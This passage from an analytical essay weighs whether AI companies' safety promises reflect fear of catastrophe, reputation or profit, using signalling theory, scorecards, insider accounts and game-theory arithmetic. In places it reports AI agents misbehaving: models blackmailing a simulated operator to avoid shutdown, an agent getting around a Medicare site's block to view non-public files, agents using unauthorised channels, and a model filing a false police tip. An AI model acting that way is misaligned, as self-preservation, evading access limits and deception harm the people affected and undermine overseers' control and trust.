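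| Subject: which risks does the cooperation cover? | Those that worry the public | Those that cost it customers, lawsuits or technology | Those that could kill huge numbers of people, even if the public ignores them |
| Scope: whom does it bind, and whom does it leave out? | Companies whose accidents would damage its own name | Rivals, with the lightest burden on itself | Everyone able to cause a disaster, itself included |
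| Defection: does restraint last when a rival breaks ranks? | While people reward it for holding firm | Until restraint loses it money | While its own restraint still lowers the danger |
| Timing: when does the company act? | After scandals, or before elections and share sales | When a bill or a competitor makes action profitable | After new evidence of danger |

### Cost and visibility

A costly signal is an act that shows a motive because someone without that motive would not find it worth doing. The idea comes from the economist Michael Spence's 1973 analysis of job markets, in which a signal separates good senders from bad ones only if the bad ones find it not worth imitating.

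In *Same Firms, Different Verdicts*, Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki (2026) looked for this pattern in the 2023 environmental records of 200 large European companies. They measured the gap between each company's climate disclosure score and its emissions. Companies that used more renewable energy and invested more in cutting pollution had narrower gaps. Gaps were wider for companies that were in a flagship stock index or had endorsed a voluntary framework for climate reporting, a step that takes about as little effort as signing an AI safety pledge.

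The study's evidence is only suggestive. Buying renewable energy directly lowers measured emissions, so part of the narrowing in the gap is automatic. Almost all the companies had endorsed the framework, which left few non-endorsers for comparison. When the researchers replaced the disclosure score with another agency's rating, the effect of index membership disappeared, but the effect of renewable energy remained.

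CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used a looser definition, under which a signal is costly if the sender pays a price for backing down. It distinguished four kinds of cost and applied them to AI:

- Tying hands: a company publicly commits itself, for example to testing its models.
- Sunk costs: a company pays from the start, for example by building test facilities.
- Installment costs: a company goes on paying in future, for example for sustained verification.
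- Reducible costs: a company pays up front but can recover the money, for example by making its models easier to interpret.

Not every safety measure helps to separate the motives. Breaking a public commitment damages a company's reputation, so keeping one shows little more than concern for that reputation. Work on interpretability may reflect commercial interest, since a more interpretable model may sell better. Spending that a company can't recover, and continues after the press has lost interest, is better evidence of fear of catastrophe.

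Even a large sacrifice can be a way to build a reputation. When Amodei called for a slowdown, the analyst Carolina Milanesi said in TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that safety credibility was "the thing public investors are being asked to pay for". If investors pay enough for it, a company with no fear of catastrophe would make the same sacrifice.

The economists Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), modelled people whose good deeds come from a hidden mixture of conviction, material reward and concern for reputation. In a simplified version of their model, a company takes a safety measure when

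V + Y + xB > C

where V is what the measure is worth to it for its own sake, Y is the money it brings in, B is the value of being admired for it, x is the chance that outsiders notice, and C is the cost. Suppose that delaying a model costs $300 million in sales, saves $50 million in repairs and would earn admiration worth $400 million. If everyone notices, even a company with V = 0 gains $150 million by delaying. If nobody can notice, only a company that values the added safety at more than $250 million will do it.

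Cost and visibility are therefore most informative when considered together, as in the Bayes example of a hidden, expensive delay. Bénabou and Tirole added that B depends on what observers infer. A visible reward makes them doubt that a good deed came from conviction. Publicity can do the same, because observers suspect that the person acted for appearances.

In February 2026 Amodei said on a podcast that Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and held it back for fear of starting an arms race. According to NDTV, he said that Anthropic lost its lead in the market as a result. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* quotes his estimate that "probably the world gained a few months".

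This is much better evidence than a pledge, but weaker than the delay in the example. Amodei himself gave the reason for waiting, and a young company might also have waited because its product wasn't ready. A company that expects to talk publicly about a delay later also has a reputational reason to delay. If that raises the chance of a delay under the reputation motive from 0.05 to 0.2, fear remains the most likely motive at 0.55, followed by reputation at 0.36 and commercial interest at 0.09.

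A more basic problem with the visibility test is that hidden good conduct rarely comes to light. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki describe "greenhushing", in which companies do well on the environment and say little about it. But Bénabou and Tirole cite studies in which fewer than 1% of charitable donations were anonymous, so unadvertised virtue may be uncommon. Leaks, lawsuits and accidents mostly expose misconduct, so outsiders see a skewed sample of what companies do in private. Companies could correct the picture by publishing their good deeds, but those deeds would then no longer be hidden.

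### Subject and scope

We would expect a company that only wants to avoid embarrassment to concentrate on the failures its customers meet, such as false answers and offensive images. We would expect one that fears catastrophe to spend money on preventing engineered pandemics and loss of control even if no customer asks about them. By this test, one criticism of Anthropic is evidence that its fear of catastrophe is sincere. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that the company's safety policies had always focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on ordinary errors and misuse of its chatbot.

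Khlaaf instead said that Anthropic had used a "veneer of safety" as marketing. Companies can choose to cooperate on a subject because it is easy to agree on. A promise about a disaster that may be years away costs less today than a promise to fix a product that millions of people use. It can also make the product seem more powerful. A company's spending on the distant risk is better evidence of its motives than how often it mentions that risk.

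The choice of which companies a safety agreement covers is also ambiguous evidence of motive. The companies most able to cause a disaster are also the strongest competitors, so a company that fears catastrophe may want to bind the same rivals as one that wants to protect its profits. For example, Olson wrote that China was unlikely to join a voluntary slowdown, so an attempt to control AI might lead to a ban on Chinese models, which some American businesses use because they are cheap. A ban could keep unsafe models out of use, but it would also remove a cheap competitor.

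The burden a company accepts reveals more about its motives than the targets it lists. If it asks for limits on rivals that it already meets itself, it gives up nothing. If it accepts a limit on its own most profitable work, or a rule that would bind it just as much if it fell behind, commercial advantage becomes a less likely explanation. Antitrust law can distort this test, because companies that would like to bind each other may leave out a limit on speed for fear of being sued.

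### Defection and timing

If a company maintains its restraint after a rival defects, that is strong evidence of conviction, especially if the public isn't watching. It is harder to interpret a company's decision to abandon its restraint. In the original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic justified its February 2026 rewrite mainly as a response to a collective action problem, since the risk depends on what every frontier developer does. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

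A company that never meant its promise would give the same explanation. But a sincere company could also act this way if it thought only the most advanced model was dangerous, because then holding back alone would protect nobody. By Amodei's account, the 2022 delay also ended once a competitor had released a chatbot.

A company's later conduct is more revealing. A company that dropped its restraint only because it had become pointless should welcome a chance to restore it and accept a joint limit that costs it money, while one that found restraint inconvenient has no such reason to do either. Outsiders can also check a company more easily if it writes down in advance what it will do when rivals defect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors", which outsiders can compare with the company's behaviour.

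Timing looks like the easiest test, because the dates are public. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* pointed out that Amodei's essay appeared the day after Anthropic's plans for a share sale became known. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the Chinese state newspaper that talk of a slowdown could make weaker revenue growth look like "responsible leadership". The newspaper has its own reasons to distrust a plan to keep America ahead of China, but the date is correct.

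The essay also followed new evidence of danger. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used unauthorised communication channels during cybersecurity tests. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Amodei contrasted such behaviour with the weaker models of 2023, when he saw little point in slowing down. Both explanations predict a statement in September 2026. The blogger Alberto read the essay as mostly honest because, he noted, Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose it.

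Comparing companies can help separate motives when the dates of one company's actions can't. Rival leaders saw the same incidents but had different plans for selling shares. Anthropic's share sale can't directly explain why Altman backed the essay, particularly as he said the same day that he would delay OpenAI's own sale. He could still have had a different commercial reason.

### Why private evidence is worth more

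Heuer suggested rating evidence by how easily someone could fake it and how much they would gain by doing so. A company can easily misstate its motives in a press release and has much to gain by doing so. Private documents are more useful because their writers had less reason to try to look good, and sworn testimony is more useful because lying under oath is a crime.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its change from a non-profit to a profit-making company produced both private writing and court testimony, with facts that no company statement on safety would have included. According to *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that question in his private journal days after telling Musk that the organisation would remain a non-profit. In May 2026 he testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, which he had not disclosed before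 (*$30B stake, Sam Altman ties*, The Indian Express).

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had once told her, wrongly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth. If she is right, outsiders learned years later about the kind of hidden conduct needed for the visibility test.

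Private evidence still needs interpretation. Yuan's *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (2026) reported Brockman's testimony that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a non-profit. Brockman may have worried about dangerous AI even while wondering how to make a billion dollars. Murati now runs a competing AI company, and Musk, whose lawyers highlighted the journal entries, owns another. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no conclusive evidence in the first two weeks of the trial and quoted the judge as saying that the case came down to whom the jurors believed. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jurors sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The case concerned the company's change of structure, so the verdict doesn't settle whether its safety promises were sincere.

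Lawsuits expose a few companies at unpredictable times. Outside inspection can cover all of them regularly, but its reliability depends on who chooses and pays the inspector. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on this with 473 plants in Gujarat, India, where polluting factories hired their own auditors. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had a separate agency recheck a fifth of their readings without warning. In the second year, they also linked the auditors' pay to accuracy.

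At plants under the ordinary audit system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system made such false reports 80% less likely, and the plants under it cut their pollution. Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they couldn't tell which one mattered most. They also warned that the results might not carry over to other industries.

AI companies currently choose their own inspectors. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI each brought in METR to review incidents in which their agents had taken harmful actions. Olson noted that industry sceptics regard METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic as disqualifying. These ties don't show that METR's reports are wrong, but a favourable report is weaker evidence when the company chose the inspector than when someone else did.

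Inspection also changes the behavior it measures. The Gujarat factories probably polluted less because they expected the regulator to receive honest reports. If an AI company behaves well while an evaluator is present, the public is safer, but nobody learns how the company would behave unobserved. To find that out, inspectors would need unannounced checks, or access to records from before they arrived.

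### Does the motive matter if the conduct is the same?

If a safety test saves someone from a cyberattack, that person has no reason to care why the company ran it. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an essay on a personal blog, argues that outsiders can't see inside a company and should follow its record instead of guessing at its motives. Arguments about sincerity can also distract people from whether a proposal is any good.

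Past conduct alone doesn't show what a company will do when conditions change. Bénabou and Tirole cite research on Switzerland, where the introduction of postal voting made it easier to vote but harder for neighbours to see who had voted. Overall turnout didn't rise, and in small communities it fell. Some people had apparently been voting to be seen, and until the change they had behaved just like people who voted out of duty.

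The same could happen with AI safety. Suppose the public loses interest in AI risk, and a company's chance of continuing an expensive safety test is then 10% if it mainly wanted a good reputation, 60% if it mainly wanted profit, and 90% if it mainly feared a catastrophe. These numbers are again invented. Under the Bayes example, the test has a 53% chance of continuing at a company that has only signed a pledge, and a 76% chance at one known to have made a hidden, expensive delay.

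Cheaper insurance against lawsuits would weaken one reason for care at companies motivated by commercial interest. Convincing proof that advanced AI is safe would weaken the motive of companies that fear catastrophe, though less care would then do less harm.

Motive matters less where the law specifies what a company must do and independent inspectors check that it does, since a cynical company then has to do much the same as a sincere one. It matters most where companies can decide for themselves. A regulator has to guess how companies will act in situations no rule covers when it decides whether to let rivals agree privately on a slower pace, or whether to let a laboratory judge when a model is too dangerous to release.

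## Do companies keep safety promises that outsiders cannot check?

Under the visibility test, how companies treat promises that nobody can check should show whether reputation or fear of catastrophe motivates them. But researchers rarely see how a company behaves in private, so they have mostly had to start with what it publishes.

### Marking the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024.

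The eight commitments were too vague to score directly, so the researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company gives access to its model weights only to staff who need it. A company earned a point only if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

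The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities and limits | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Attack their own models to find dangers (red-teaming) | 35% |
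| Use AI against society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so a company that feared catastrophe would guard them closely. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments, and at least ten scored zero on protecting weights. The average for this commitment is 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results table, the lowest of the eight either way. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which scores zero in the text and 100% in the table.

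These scores measure what companies disclosed. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a low score on the others may mean that a company did the work without disclosing it. Companies may have said nothing about how they protect model weights because the details could help thieves. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each earned two of the three points by describing their precautions in general terms, and the other companies could probably have done the same without much risk.

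A company's silence is weaker evidence of neglect on some subjects than on others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all companies protect their model weights well, and that 30% of those say so publicly. The chance that a silent company protects its weights well is then 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.5), or 41%. Now suppose half of all companies pay outsiders who report flaws, and 95% of those advertise the reward, since a reward nobody knows about attracts no reports. A silent company then has only a 5% chance of offering one. Eight companies scored zero on rewards, so most of them probably had none for AI flaws.

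High marks can mislead too. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many of them made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company did something else that contradicted it. Meta, for example, earned its point on child protection for working with child safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

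The clearest pattern is that all 16 companies described their models' capabilities, but only five reported their safety evaluations. Wang and colleagues attributed the capability reporting to market forces. Both kinds of report fall under the one commitment that required publication, so secrecy about security can't explain the gap. Commercial interest explains it well, because customers buy models for their capabilities.

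The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. That could mean cooperation makes companies more careful, or that careful companies join. Part of the gap also comes from the scoring method, since companies earned a point for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, and most of them earned it through the Forum. The Forum's members also make the most capable models, to which more of the questions apply.

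### What the safety frameworks promise

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after the 2024 Seoul summit. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored them on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

The researchers, at the non-profit SaferAI, acknowledged that low scores may be natural in such a young field. To see what was already possible, they took the best mark any company had earned on each criterion. A company that copied all of these practices would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest on governance, where the best existing practices would earn 75% and the median company earned 20%. Improving governance needs no scientific breakthrough, and a company can appoint a senior executive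 to be responsible for risk at any time. Yet the median score for having one was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

Most of the frameworks also promise so little that they are hard to break. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or would act "as appropriate", without stating who decides. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Even an outsider who read every internal document might be unable to tell whether a company had kept its promises.

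The law may encourage this vagueness. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a framework and lets the state fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. The state can enforce a precise promise much more easily than a promise to act "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues marked only the written commitments, and a company might do more than it writes down. But a company that wants to be free to do less also has a reason to write vaguely.

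### Everyday harms and extreme risks

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rough version of the subject test, a test of which risks a company works on. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. One area, current harms, includes safety benchmarks, privacy and serious incidents. Another, "existential safety", covers companies' plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

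| Company | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | B− |
| Meta | D− | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | C− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | C− | F | D |
| xAI | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D− | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | D− |

Seven of the nine companies did better on current harms than on existential safety, and xAI and Mistral failed both. Every company did better on information sharing, the area outsiders see most easily, than on existential safety. We would expect this pattern if companies cooperate on safety to protect their reputations.

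The grades don't settle the question, because the two tasks differ in difficulty. Companies know how to label images or protect users' data, but nobody knows how to control an AI much cleverer than people. The reviewers graded against absolute standards, so a company that worked hard on an unsolved problem could still get a D. They found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy" for such systems, but ranked these three companies above the rest for their research and their support of outside researchers. None of the 37 indicators measures how much a company spends on each kind of risk.

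The Future of Life Institute's grading criteria also reflected its own views. Under information sharing, companies could gain credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on superintelligence, which the institute supports. Another indicator was whether they completed the institute's questionnaire. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai did, while xAI failed to for the first time. The institute says it publishes the grades to create "reputational pressure", which can only work on companies that care what its readers think.

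Some of the answers revealed conduct that outsiders would not otherwise have seen. According to the Future of Life Institute's full report, OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing fits with its own use of new models. It replied that outsiders finished their tests "only... after some period of broad internal use". A reviewer can fairly object that a dangerous model might do damage inside the company before anyone independent has examined it. But OpenAI drew that criticism by answering a question that the other companies left open.

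Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. The better policies listed several ways to report a concern, including anonymous ones, but even the leaders scored at or near zero on how they would investigate a report. Employees can see the reporting channels beforehand, but they find out how well a company investigates only after taking the risk of reporting.

Sometimes a company can't check whether its own promise is being kept. After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, journalists pressed Amodei about Claude's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he didn't know how the military had used Claude, but said the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. He may be right, but he couldn't verify it.

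### What rivals found when they looked

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, which gave each company a closer look at the other than the public gets. Each gave the other access through its developer API, and both published their findings on their own websites on 27 August. Anthropic's report, by Bowman and colleagues, covered OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, alongside Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI reported on the two Claude models.

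Anthropic's researchers looked for flattery, help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation and the ability to undermine safety tests. All the models except o3 tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, to some degree. Every model from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid being shut down when the researchers gave it a clear opportunity and a strong reason.

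OpenAI's researchers found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's instructions conflicted with them. The Claude models were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. On factual questions meant to provoke invented answers, Claude refused up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more things up.

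OpenAI and Anthropic both published results that embarrassed them, and Anthropic praised OpenAI's o3. A company that cared only about winning customers from the other would not have done that. But publishing did them little harm. OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier, so it could present the faults as those of an older generation. Each company also knew that the other would publish, which gave it a reason to be frank about its own weaknesses.

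### Do companies hide safety research for commercial reasons?

Critics often suspect that AI companies keep safety research private because it is valuable. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes a better product, so publishing it helps rivals. The results can also be embarrassing, and customers might choose a competitor that reported fewer problems because it had tested less.

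Outsiders can look for evidence of a company's motives in what it keeps secret, because each motive gives a reason to hide different material. A company that fears catastrophe would withhold details that help people misuse a model, but share methods that reduce the danger so that its rivals can use them. A company protecting its profits would keep those methods to itself. One protecting its reputation would publish them and withhold bad results.

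The record is mixed. The large laboratories publish a lot of research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on detecting dangerous abilities, and rivals can use much of it. This counts against a purely commercial explanation, although publishing also helps them recruit researchers. But 11 of the 16 companies in the White House study reported no safety evaluations. Most of them build less powerful models, so fear that disclosure would endanger the world can't be a strong reason for their silence. Wang and colleagues thought companies could probably disclose more without hurting their finances, reputation or security.

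Commercial secrecy explains some of AI companies' silence about safety but can't excuse all of it. In August 2025, the month Anthropic and OpenAI published their joint tests, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for safety evaluations. It was willing to let a rival look for faults in its model, but not use the model to build a competing product. Most companies could share far more safety information on that basis than they do.

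### What insiders wrote and said

When OpenAI's founders announced the organisation in December 2015, they said they would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. A few weeks later Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed. OpenAI published the email in March 2024 to answer the claim in Musk's lawsuit that it had betrayed its mission.

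Sutskever's email shows that reputation was a motive for a promise of openness that had looked purely public-spirited, since by his account openness helped with hiring. The email also complicates the usual suspicion of secrecy. He was replying to an argument that open research could help reckless people build dangerous AI, and by his account secrecy would be safer.

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if somebody was going to do it, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The argument that someone worse would build AI was therefore part of the founders' private thinking before OpenAI existed. But Altman was trying to win over a rich man who feared both AI and Google, so he had reason to tailor even a private letter. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they wouldn't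 accept a structure that could let him become a dictator through AI.

In July 2023 OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. No outsider could check how much the team received. Ten months later Kahn reported in Fortune, citing several people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". These accounts are the most direct evidence that a frontier company neglected a promise that outsiders could not check. They came from people who had fallen out with their employer, but nobody else was in a position to know. Murati's testimony about the safety board has the same strength and weakness.

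Jacob Coxon's account after resigning from Anthropic in September 2026 suggests that AI executives' fear of catastrophe is sincere. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and had moved partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He wrote that the fear of extinction was "not a marketing stunt". He said executives toned down their language to sound sensible in the press and expressed fear in private.

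If he is right, the leaders of these companies fear a catastrophe more than they admit, and the common accusation that they exaggerate the danger to sell products is wrong about many of them. He still concluded that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. According to Yeniçağ's report on his posts, *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he thought many people at OpenAI hadn't properly taken in the risks. He thought people at Anthropic understood the risks well but had joined the race because they believed nobody else would behave responsibly. He considered Anthropic's safety work sincere, but didn't think any company could build such systems responsibly unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

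Coxon had been at Anthropic for less than a year, and he wanted a coordinated slowdown, which gave him a reason to describe his colleagues as frightened. But Evan Hubinger, who stayed at the company and leads its research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reported that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said that Anthropic was doing its best but wasn't on track to solve the problem for superintelligence.

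Anthropic benefits from a reputation for taking danger seriously, so talk of extinction from its staff is weak evidence that they fear it. An admission that the company has no plan is stronger evidence, because it undermines Anthropic's claim to be the safest developer. Coxon also backed his words with a pledge to donate his shares, which he had made by 19 November, the day Anthropic went public, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. The evidence from both men makes it likely that fear of catastrophe is real inside Anthropic, but that fear clearly hadn't stopped the company from racing.

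Outsiders depend on people like Coxon, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers a month later may make such people rarer. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reported that the three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

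Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages. A company has to protect secrets, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while doing something useful. Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, its remaining researchers now have reason to be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had already concluded in July that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with their policies.

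### How quickly did companies report their agents' intrusions?

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) entered or misused outside computer systems during tests at several companies. The developer was often the first to learn what had happened, so it could decide whether and when to tell the victim.

On 18 June OpenAI's researchers had an agent look up public spending on medicines in Australia. A website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some of the information. The agent got around this, viewed files that weren't public and wrote files to an internal server. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

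OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, during a review begun after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It told the Australian agency on 10 September, through a public mailbox that researchers usually use to report possible flaws, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Altman that the company had taken "way too long". According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long' to reveal agents*, OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". The agency took five more days to alert the country's cyber intelligence service, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) described emails and texts that revealed other government delays.

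During automated testing on 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It falsely claimed that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description. Anthropic had told the model not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but hadn't forbidden it to submit forms. Anthropic told the police in the week of 9 October, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Khaama Press' *Anthropic Reports AI Misbehavior on US Government Websites* reported that the site had flagged the tip as spam and that no investigator had read it.

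| | Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Philadelphia tip (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 18 June | 18 July |
| Company discovered it | 11 August, after 54 days | Late September, after about ten weeks |
| Company told the victim | 10 September, 30 days later | Week of 9 October, one to two weeks later |
| Total delay | 84 days | About 80 days |

The September date comes from the White House, which said that Anthropic had discovered "various prior incidents" late that month. Using that date assumes that the police tip was one of them.

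Most of each delay passed before the company knew anything was wrong, which suggests that both companies were poor at monitoring their own agents rather than that they were concealing problems. OpenAI looked properly only after the Hugging Face attack had become public. That timing fits a company protecting its reputation, but it also fits engineers who hadn't imagined the problem. A company that feared losing control of its models would have wanted such monitoring from the start.

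Anthropic seems to have moved faster than OpenAI once the companies knew what had happened. A month is a long time for a company to check facts before warning a government that it has been inside the government's server. European data protection law gives organisations 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data. That law didn't govern the Medicare case, but it shows that companies can send a first warning before they finish investigating. But Anthropic's public report named none of the affected organisations. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that some of them had asked not to be named, so the public learned about Philadelphia from the police's own statement.

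Both companies nevertheless owned up to things that their victims apparently hadn't noticed. A company that finds such an incident and cares only about its own interests will report it when

K < pL

where K is what it costs to report the incident, p is the chance that somebody else will expose it, and L is the extra cost of being caught hiding it. With invented values of K = 20 and L = 100, it reports only if the chance of exposure is above 20%. After the Hugging Face attack that chance was probably higher than usual, because governments and journalists were looking for similar cases and servers keep logs. The disclosures are therefore consistent with plain self-interest, but they would be surprising from companies that thought they could get away with silence.

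Governments have started to change these incentives. On 9 October the White House said that AI companies must notify the organisations their models affect. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that on 10 November the Australian government, which called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, announced that it would legislate to make frontier companies report incidents rapidly and accept independent evaluation, with "significant penalties" if they don't comply.

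Penalties raise L, and independent evaluators raise p. If the chance of exposure is 5%, a company with the costs above stays silent, because 5% of 100 is less than 20. If a penalty for hiding the incident raises L to 500, the company reports it, because 5% of 500 is 25.

The government also accepted a recommendation to explore limits on how regulators can use a company's reports against it. Such limits would lower K, and if K fell from 20 to 4, the company would report even without a higher penalty. The announcement didn't mention these limits, and a government angry about a break-in may not want to be lenient with the company that reported it. But if the government punishes confession heavily and rarely catches concealment, companies will learn to keep quiet.

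## Does cooperation based on reputation survive intense competition?

A company that keeps a promise for the sake of its reputation weighs what it would gain by breaking the promise now against what it would lose later. Competition changes both the gain and the loss.

### How competition changes the repeated game

In the repeated game, a company holds back only if the weight d it puts on the next period is at least (T − R)/(T − P), where R is the payoff for holding back, T the payoff for cheating and P the payoff afterwards. With R = 10, T = 14 and P = 4, the threshold is 0.4.

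Suppose customers flock to whoever releases the strongest model first, so a company that skips its safety tests earns 30 instead of 14. The threshold rises to 20/26, or 0.77. If others also have only a one-in-four chance of noticing the skipped tests in each period, the company keeps testing only when 1.5d is at least 20(1 − d), so d must be at least 0.93.

| Payoff from cheating (T) | Others always notice | Notice half the time | Notice a quarter of the time |
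|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

A company with a d of 0.7 would keep its promise in only three of these nine cases.

Extra rivals also raise the gain from cheating. Suppose n equal companies share a market worth M, a cheat takes the whole market for one period, and nobody earns anything afterwards. Then R is M/n, T is M and P is 0, so the threshold is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two companies and 0.8 for five. Competition can also shorten the future a company expects to have. If a company values next year's profit at 95% of this year's but sees a 25% chance of falling out of the race by then, its d is 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71.

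Growth, by contrast, makes cooperation easier to sustain. If every payoff grows by 20% a year, a company with a d of 0.65 behaves as if its d were 0.78, because the profits it would lose later are bigger than today's. That is just enough to keep it from cheating even when cheating pays 30. But this only works if the payoff from cheating grows no faster than the other payoffs.

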